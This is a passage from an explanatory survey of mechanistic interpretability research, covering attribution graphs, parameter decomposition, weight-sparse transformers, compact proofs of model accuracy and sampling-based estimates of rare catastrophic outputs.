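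Li and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that a sign can predict a rule while working against it. However, the reversal appeared when they classified heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they did to make the predictions, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. The question models are therefore the clearer example of prediction without a causal role, although a backup could also hide the effect of an ablation in those models.

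In the same experiments, flattening all the attention in the parenthesis models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it greatly changed many models' answers on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems dispensable when ablated on ordinary inputs may therefore be responsible for the behaviour on unusual ones.

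This kind of prediction works like a blood test for disease. It relies on researchers having already observed the behaviour of many similar models and knowing which two rules to look for. It supports few conclusions about how the parts of any one model combine.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does rely on mechanism. It checks whether the model, on a new prompt, is still using an algorithm that it is known to use when it succeeds. If not, the answer is probably wrong.

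For indirect object identification, one variable in the algorithm is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers first find the directions in the model's activations that hold this variable, by training for interchange interventions that succeed. Suppose the new prompt is the usual one about Mary and John, where the answer is the first name. They then

1. run the model on the new prompt and record the value of the variable;
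2. take a familiar prompt that the model gets right, such as one where Alice gives something to Bob and the answer is the second name;
3. copy the recorded value into that run, which should change the answer from "Bob" to "Alice";
4. repeat this with other familiar prompts and count how often the answer changes as it should.

If the copied value works nearly everywhere, the model has represented the variable properly and will probably answer the new prompt correctly. Huang and colleagues call this *counterfactual simulation*.

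They tried it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. These included PriceTag, which asks whether a price is between two others; RAVEL, which tests factual knowledge; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction. For each task they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but kept the rule that determines the right answer. The baselines were the model's own confidence and a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations chosen without regard to the mechanism. The table shows one of the two changes for each task. The scores have the same meaning as before, except that they now apply to ranking a right answer above a wrong one.

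| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
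| UnlearnHP, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, where an ordinary probe beat it on PriceTag, 0.96 to 0.91. The probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed, presumably because it had learned signs of success that happened to hold for prices in dollars. The variable is a better predictor because the model's answer depends on it.

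The advantage is smallest where researchers know least about the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from international law to abstract algebra, and the only algorithm its questions share is choosing one of several options. Some activations in early layers also predicted errors poorly even though the interchange tests showed they had a causal effect, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

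On the indirect object task, a single variable identified wrong answers almost perfectly, while whole circuits failed to reproduce most of them. The two tests used different models, but they also have different requirements. Huang and colleagues read the variable from the intact model, where every other part could already have corrupted it. A circuit has to produce the same corruption using only the parts it includes, and in GPT-2 small much of the corruption came from parts outside the 26-head circuit, which the test replaced with averages.

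This makes counterfactual simulation more useful for checking answers than for predicting them. It requires running the model on the new prompt, then again on each familiar prompt used in the comparison. It flags answers that may be wrong but doesn't identify which input caused the failure or what the model will do instead. It also requires a description of how the model works when it answers correctly, which researchers have for comparing prices but only in outline for answering exam questions.

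## Combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model

Counterfactual simulation checks one prompt at a time, and most detailed explanations of language models are also local. A circuit covers one task, and the most detailed maps of a large model's computation cover a single prompt. But a claim about the whole model, such as that it never takes a certain kind of action, has to hold for every prompt. Collecting more local explanations may not be enough to support such a claim, because two explanations that each work on their own prompt can contradict each other when combined.

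### When two explanations can be merged

Suppose three units contribute to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The numbers are invented.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Whole model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | −6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a model has components A, B and C, and the effects of B and C cancel out on prompt 1. A researcher who ablates both gets the same output as before and may conclude that A explains the answer. On prompt 2, B explains the answer. Merging the two explanations gives A and B, but those components alone produce the wrong answer on prompt 1 because C is no longer there to cancel B's effect.

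*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that prevents this. The model must still give the right result when any combination of the units left out of an explanation is removed, not just all of them at once. Under this rule, A alone fails on prompt 1, because removing C but keeping B changes the lead from 4 to −2. The explanation has to include all three units, which also give the right result on prompt 2.

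In general, let $S_1$ be the set of units that explains input $x_1$, and write $f(x_1 \mid T)$ for the output when only the units in $T$ are kept. The rule requires

$$f(x_1 \mid T) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ that contains } S_1.$$

If the same holds for a second input $x_2$ and its set $S_2$, researchers can choose $T = S_1 \cup S_2$. This contains both sets, so the merged explanation works on both inputs. The usual circuit test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once, checks only one of these combinations, so it doesn't guarantee that a merged explanation will work.

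### How an attribution graph explains one prompt

An *attribution graph* shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

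The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It has sparse features, like an SAE, but it imitates the computation of the MLP layers instead of rebuilding activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

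Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero.

Using these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features produced the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones, but a replacement that differs this often is still a poor substitute for the original.

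To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. At each layer and token position, they add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their original values. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. This match is no evidence that the features explain anything, because a transcoder that always predicted zero would also match, with error terms equal to the full MLP outputs.

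Freezing these values makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If a feature has strength 2 and its connection to a later feature has weight 1.5, it adds 3 to the later feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

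For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

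### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their published cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

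Error terms are one reason for the failures. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with jumbled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. Failures on unusual prompts like this matter because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write them.

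The paths themselves can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in a graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the corrected replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects could end up badly wrong.

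*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true mechanism is known to show that a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same behaviour. A graph of these shortcuts could predict the output correctly on familiar inputs but mislead readers about what would happen if an intermediate step failed.

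Frozen attention patterns cause a different problem. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original kind of graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Before the step that turns attention scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

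$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (f_i \cdot W f_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features $f_i$ and $f_j$ at the two positions, and $W$ is a fixed matrix for the head.

In the example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the feature for such names at "Sally" in 3 to 10 percent of the heads made Haiku predict other typical aunts' names instead. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to suppress the feature in fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that some of the others had been compensating.

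This method still doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions, although the positions compete for attention. It also uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear, and the measured influence may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

Progress on the error terms has been slower. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms. Over 100 prompts, a new transcoder design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a design that handles each layer separately. Even with the new design, more than a third of the influence begins at error terms. Arora and colleagues avoid the replacement model by tracing circuits through the original model's MLP neurons, which they found to be as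 sparse a basis as SAE features.

### Combining many graphs

Even perfect graphs would be hard to merge if they contained different features that served the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become narrower as the transcoder grew. Lindsey and colleagues can tell that a mechanism generalises when the same features and connections appear in several graphs, but they warn that this gives only a lower bound on how widely it generalises, because different features may belong to the same mechanism.

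A more direct approach is to look at connections that don't depend on the prompt. A transcoder feature writes in fixed directions and a later feature reads from a fixed direction, so the dot product of these directions gives a fixed weight between the two features. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them. Such a weight, known as interference, has no effect on what the model does in practice.

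Ameisen and colleagues filter these weights by how often the features are active together:

$$V'_{st} = V_{st}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

where $V_{st}$ is the weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their strengths, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many inputs. If the features never fire together, the result is zero. This removes much of the interference, but it would also hide a connection through which one feature always prevents the other from firing. For safety this could be a serious omission, because a suppressed behaviour may return when the suppression fails.

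The approach worked well for adding two numbers below 100, a domain with only 10,000 possible problems. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku works out the last digit from 6 and 9 while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least 10 of the problems, most of the permanent connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for numbers ending in 5.

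This account covers a whole task, using parts that also explain single prompts. Its predictions are imperfect, though. Suppressing the features for 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92 (from 6 + 6). And researchers could list every possible addition problem, which they can't do for deception or most other behaviour.

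### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues use a method called *adversarial parameter decomposition* to break down the network's weights instead of its activations. The method keeps the network's architecture, so any combination of the pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

Each piece is a *rank-one* matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes in one direction. If a piece reads the first number of its input and writes in the direction (3, 1), the input (2, 5) produces 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2). The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces plus a small remainder:

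$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $u_c$ the direction in which it writes. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Training then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty keeps these values low, so that few pieces count as needed.
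2. The method scales each piece by a random amount between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be fully removed, partly removed or left alone.
3. It also searches for the combination of scalings, within the same limits, that changes the output most.
4. It adjusts the pieces and the importance values so that the output changes as little as possible in steps 2 and 3.

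Another penalty discourages pieces from being important too often. Without it, a single rank-one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. A further term keeps the remainder small.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. The model needed an average of 205 pieces to process each token. Many pieces had a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be". Some acted across several components of the model. For example, one pair made several attention heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, a behaviour researchers usually credit to a single "previous token" head.

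Keeping all the pieces and leaving out only the remainder raised the model's average prediction loss only slightly, from 2.71 to 2.72. Scaling each piece by its importance raised the loss to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9 percent of its training. So the short explanations leave out much of what the model learned in the other 91 percent.

### Why robustness matters, and how much there is

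Bushnaq and colleagues use a fake decomposition to show that reproducing the output isn't enough. For each training input, someone invents one piece that produces the right output and labels it important on that input only. One more piece makes the total equal the real weights. Every explanation then has a single piece and a perfect score, but the pieces form a lookup table that contains nothing about how the network works and fails on any new input.

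A fake explanation that invents separate pieces for each input fails when unneeded pieces can be present in any combination, because the pieces invented for other inputs interfere with the right one. Allowing any combination also makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number that activated at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given.

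The trained decomposition only partly meets this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 40.2 the altered model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

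This doesn't rule out merging explanations, because merging requires only that the pieces needed on other inputs do no harm on this one, and an adversary can choose much stranger combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness may be undesirable, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects from circuits that play almost no part in the normal answer. They don't know how much robustness is enough. As one improvement, they suggest aiming the search at combinations of pieces that matter on other inputs, which would test merging more directly.

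Robustness keeps the explanations consistent, but it also makes them longer. In one case study, the model has to predict the closing bracket after "< u , v". Without the adversarial search, 14 pieces were enough to predict it, but this explanation failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to restore. With the search, the explanation for a shorter prompt, "< u", needed 162 pieces. As researchers merge more inputs, the merged set grows towards all 10,000 pieces, which is nearly the whole network.

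A list of pieces also doesn't show what they compute together. Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs between their pieces, but they stress that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the computation. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. An edge records how strongly one piece influenced another on one input, but not the rule that connects them. If a piece contributed 3 on this prompt, its contribution at twice the activation might be 6, or still 3 if a later step has levelled off. A full account would need those rules, especially at the MLP neurons, where the pieces interact nonlinearly. Bushnaq and colleagues have only done a preliminary study of these interactions, and their results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case.

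### Training models that come apart more easily

A different strategy is to change the network so that it is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight can't cause interference, and each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

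On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same prediction loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are still not part of the explanation of this task.

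Another circuit led to successful predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if it is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough to call for two brackets. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The model should therefore close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the circuit implied. These predictions, made from knowing what the parts compute, held for the full, unpruned model.

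Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were chosen because they seemed simple. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

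Small circuits can still misrepresent what a model computes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had tested the circuits with mean ablation, which they admit is an imperfect measure.

Explaining each part on all inputs from the start would reduce the work of merging single-input explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so even a complete set of these explanations would leave open how the weights act together.

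### Do findings transfer to other models?

Sparse models would be more useful if findings from them also held for dense models, and there is some evidence that they do. Long lists fooled both sparse models and dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match the computations of an existing dense model, with learned maps, called *bridges*, that translate between sparse and dense activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building such a sparse partner for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

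Whether a finding transfers from one model to another depends on the exact claim. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, sit in a similar place, appear at a similar time in training, interact similarly with other components, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

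Trott tested two of these, place and time, on attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs of each. This attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variation in its strength. The heads' positions varied much more. So a researcher can expect a new Pythia model to develop a head that attends to the previous token, and say roughly when, but still has to search for it. He measured only where heads attend, which doesn't establish that they do the same job. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia and found that the two families appeared to solve indirect object identification differently, which is a reason not to assume that more complicated mechanisms transfer.

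Even a small change to a model can make an explanation of it out of date. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and then drew attribution graphs using a transcoder trained before the edit. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score. Developers who update a model therefore can't assume that old explanations still apply, especially on the prompts the update was meant to change.

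## Proofs and estimates built from an account of the parts

Someone can explain a network's parts in detail without making any claim about the whole. Two research programmes try to use an account of the parts to calculate how often the whole network will be right, or how often it will do something dangerous, across all inputs in a stated range. One aims for proofs, while the other aims for estimates that may be wrong but should beat the usual method of running the network on random inputs and counting the outcomes.

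### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The work on proofs began with models small enough to check on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the average model got 99.92 percent of them right.

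Their account of these models has two main parts. The first is the attention circuit, which determines how much weight the head gives each number. A number's score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, almost regardless of which number is in the last position, where the model gives its answer. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39 and 12 times as much as 38.

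The copying circuit determines what the head writes. When the head attends fully to one number, that number's logit rises about 21.7 above the others, on average. The copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only 1 input in 7,000 contains nothing larger. A direct route from the last number to the output bypasses the head, but it typically contributes only about 2.5.

On the input 12, 39, 40, 20, these averages give 40 about 77.5 percent of the attention and 39 about 22.5 percent. This puts the logit for 40 about (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.7 ≈ 12 above the logit for 39, and the direct route is too weak to reverse that. On the harder input 39, 39, 40, 39, the three 39s together get nearly as much attention as the 40, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5, and the direct route could reverse it.

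### How the account shortens a proof

The theorem is that a particular model's accuracy is at least some number. The proof starts with a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives a result above the model's true accuracy. The rest of the proof is a record of that calculation for the particular model. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

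| Proof | What it uses | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | The split into separate routes | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | The full account of attention and copying | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input would make the proof at least 64 times as long.

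The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. For the input 12, 35, 40, 20, the researchers check simpler inputs that keep the 40 and the final 20 and use at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 12, 40, 20 and 35, 35, 40, 20. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, because mixing smaller numbers does no more harm than repeating the worst of them. There are at most $64^3$ (about 262,000) combinations of largest, last and other number, hence the name "cubic". The proof is 4 million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

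The sub-cubic proof avoids checking even these combinations by relying on the details of the account. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the researchers can treat them all as one case and assume the worst copying that any of them could cause. They also assume the worst contribution from the direct route, whatever the last number is. If the model's answer would still be right under these assumptions, they count the input as correct. Otherwise they count it as an error, even though the model may well get it right. The model is as accurate as before, but this proof guarantees an accuracy of only 0.702.

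Some of this loss comes from taking the worst case for each part separately. Suppose two parts contribute 0 and 10 on some inputs, and 10 and 0 on the rest. Their total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss. When one part varies mainly with something that also affects the other, they move the first part's average into the other part before looking for the worst case. Without this step, a proof with about the same number of operations guarantees only 0.349, so accounting for how the parts vary together raised the guarantee by 35 percentage points.

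The guarantee depends on the quality of the account as well as its length. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that, for proofs of a given type, the guarantee tended to be tighter in models whose attention scores fitted the simple description more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, with a tight guarantee indicating accuracy and a short proof indicating simplicity.

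### Why small unexplained errors ruin a proof

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal ablation*, in which the unexplained parts take the most damaging values rather than average or resampled ones. This is stricter than the adversarial ablation in parameter decomposition, because a proof has to cover every combination, not only those a search finds.

Small errors can then add up to a useless guarantee if they pass through several components. Suppose that the account of each layer is off by 1 unit. Suppose also that a layer can at most double an error that reaches it, but leaves the size of most errors unchanged. In the worst case, every error points in the direction that later layers double, so the total error after layer $k$ is

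$$e_k = 2e_{k-1} + 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e_L = 2^L - 1.$$

If the errors instead point in unrelated directions and the layers don't stretch them, they partly cancel, and their total is about $\sqrt{L}$.

| Layers | Typical total error | Worst-case total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1,048,575 |

If the right answer leads by 10 units, the typical error is too small to change the answer at any of these depths, but a worst-case proof fails for networks of four or more layers. With 20 layers, the error in the explanation of each layer would have to shrink about 100,000-fold before the worst-case error fell below 10 units.

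Gross and colleagues ran into this problem inside a single attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Its main pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest of the finished table loses little. But when they simplified each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee on accuracy trivial. They could rule out the worst case only by multiplying the full matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors fail to build up.

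### Proofs for larger networks

Since then, researchers have proved results about parts of larger networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the search for circuits in image models that come with provable guarantees. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the SAEs and transcoders of language models.

Ladner and Althoff start with a sentence and many versions of it with some words replaced by synonyms. They draw a continuous region around the activations these versions produce at one layer. A verification program then proves a limit on how far the SAE or transcoder can be from the real computation anywhere in that region.

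For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the limit was typically below 1 for every number in the residual stream. This is not very tight, since swapping synonyms can change the residual stream itself by that much. In later layers, both the limits and the largest errors found by direct search were higher. The SAEs are therefore less accurate there, and the limits are not higher just because the verifier overestimates the error.

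Retraining the SAE at layer 6 with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90 percent. Yet of the 20 strongest features on a sentence, only 2 or 3 provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. This is probably due in part to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21 percent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

All of these guarantees cover one layer at a time. A guarantee about the whole model has to track the region of possible activations through every attention and MLP layer, and that region often becomes too large to be informative. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block separately, then check that the region leaving one block fits inside the region assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions they can handle are still about five times too small. Whole-model proofs face much the same obstacle as the short proofs about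 four numbers, because in both, worst cases grow from one step to the next.

### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that funded their project, has since made this kind of estimate its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the purpose. Suppose developers have a second program that can tell whether a model's output is catastrophic. If only one input in a billion produces such an output, they would probably find none by running the model on a million inputs, so they could not measure the risk or remove it through training.

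The Center's researchers think that one can do better by using knowledge of a network's structure. Their central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every network architecture there is an algorithm (the estimator) that takes the network's weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ of its structure and an error tolerance $\varepsilon$. The explanation may be about as long as the weights. The estimator would estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, in about the same computing time.

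As it stands, this would be trivially true, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The researchers therefore split the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The explanation has to be the same for every context, and the estimator $G$ has to do well on average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

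$M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. To match 10,000 samples ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the estimator must have a typical error of at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. This has no formal definition yet, but it roughly means deducing the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests only that a network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network outputs 1 everywhere, the researchers believe that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator needs that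 explanation before it can return 1.

The formula (A AND B) AND (B AND C), where A, B and C are independent coin flips, shows what an explanation might contribute. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the simplest estimate for the whole formula is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because B appears in both brackets. The explanation would include the fact that the brackets share B, and the estimator would correct for it.

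The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the Center's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle is a bold conjecture. If it holds in general, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

### Three conditions, each true once in a million

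The Center's own example shows how much can depend on the way parts combine. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true of a model's output, and each is true on one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Directly measuring the probability that all the conditions hold would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can measure the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples.

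But the answer changes completely if the conditions are connected.

| How the conditions are connected | Probability that all three are true |
|---|---|
| At least two of them never occur together | 0 |
| Independent | $10^{-18}$ |
| A shared trigger on one input in a trillion makes all three true; otherwise independent | about $10^{-12}$ |
| Always true together | $10^{-6}$ |

In every row, each condition is true on one input in a million. Knowing everything about each condition separately is therefore compatible with a risk of zero, of $10^{-18}$, or of $10^{-6}$, which is a trillion times larger. The shared trigger is the most worrying case in practice. A study of single conditions would almost certainly miss it, because it accounts for only a millionth of the occasions on which any one condition is true. Yet it makes the catastrophe a million times more likely than it would be if the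 conditions were independent.

### Estimates for wide random networks

The first published success of this programme concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) drew the weights of MLPs at random and estimated each network's average output over inputs from a normal distribution. Each estimate is for one particular network with fixed weights, not for random networks in general.

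Their method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the average activations of single neurons. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which describe how neurons vary alone and in pairs. Higher-order cumulants describe patterns that averages and covariances leave out, and are all zero for a normal distribution.

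Averages alone are not enough to estimate a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron subtracts one quantity from another and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Both quantities are normally distributed with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. The neuron always outputs 0 if the two quantities are always equal, but its output averages about 0.56 if they are independent. The covariance distinguishes these two cases, but covariances don't capture every dependence. For example, two independent coin flips and their XOR have zero covariance in every pair but a nonzero third-order cumulant.

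At each layer, the method does the following:

1. It multiplies the cumulants by the layer's weights, which is exact for the cumulants it holds.
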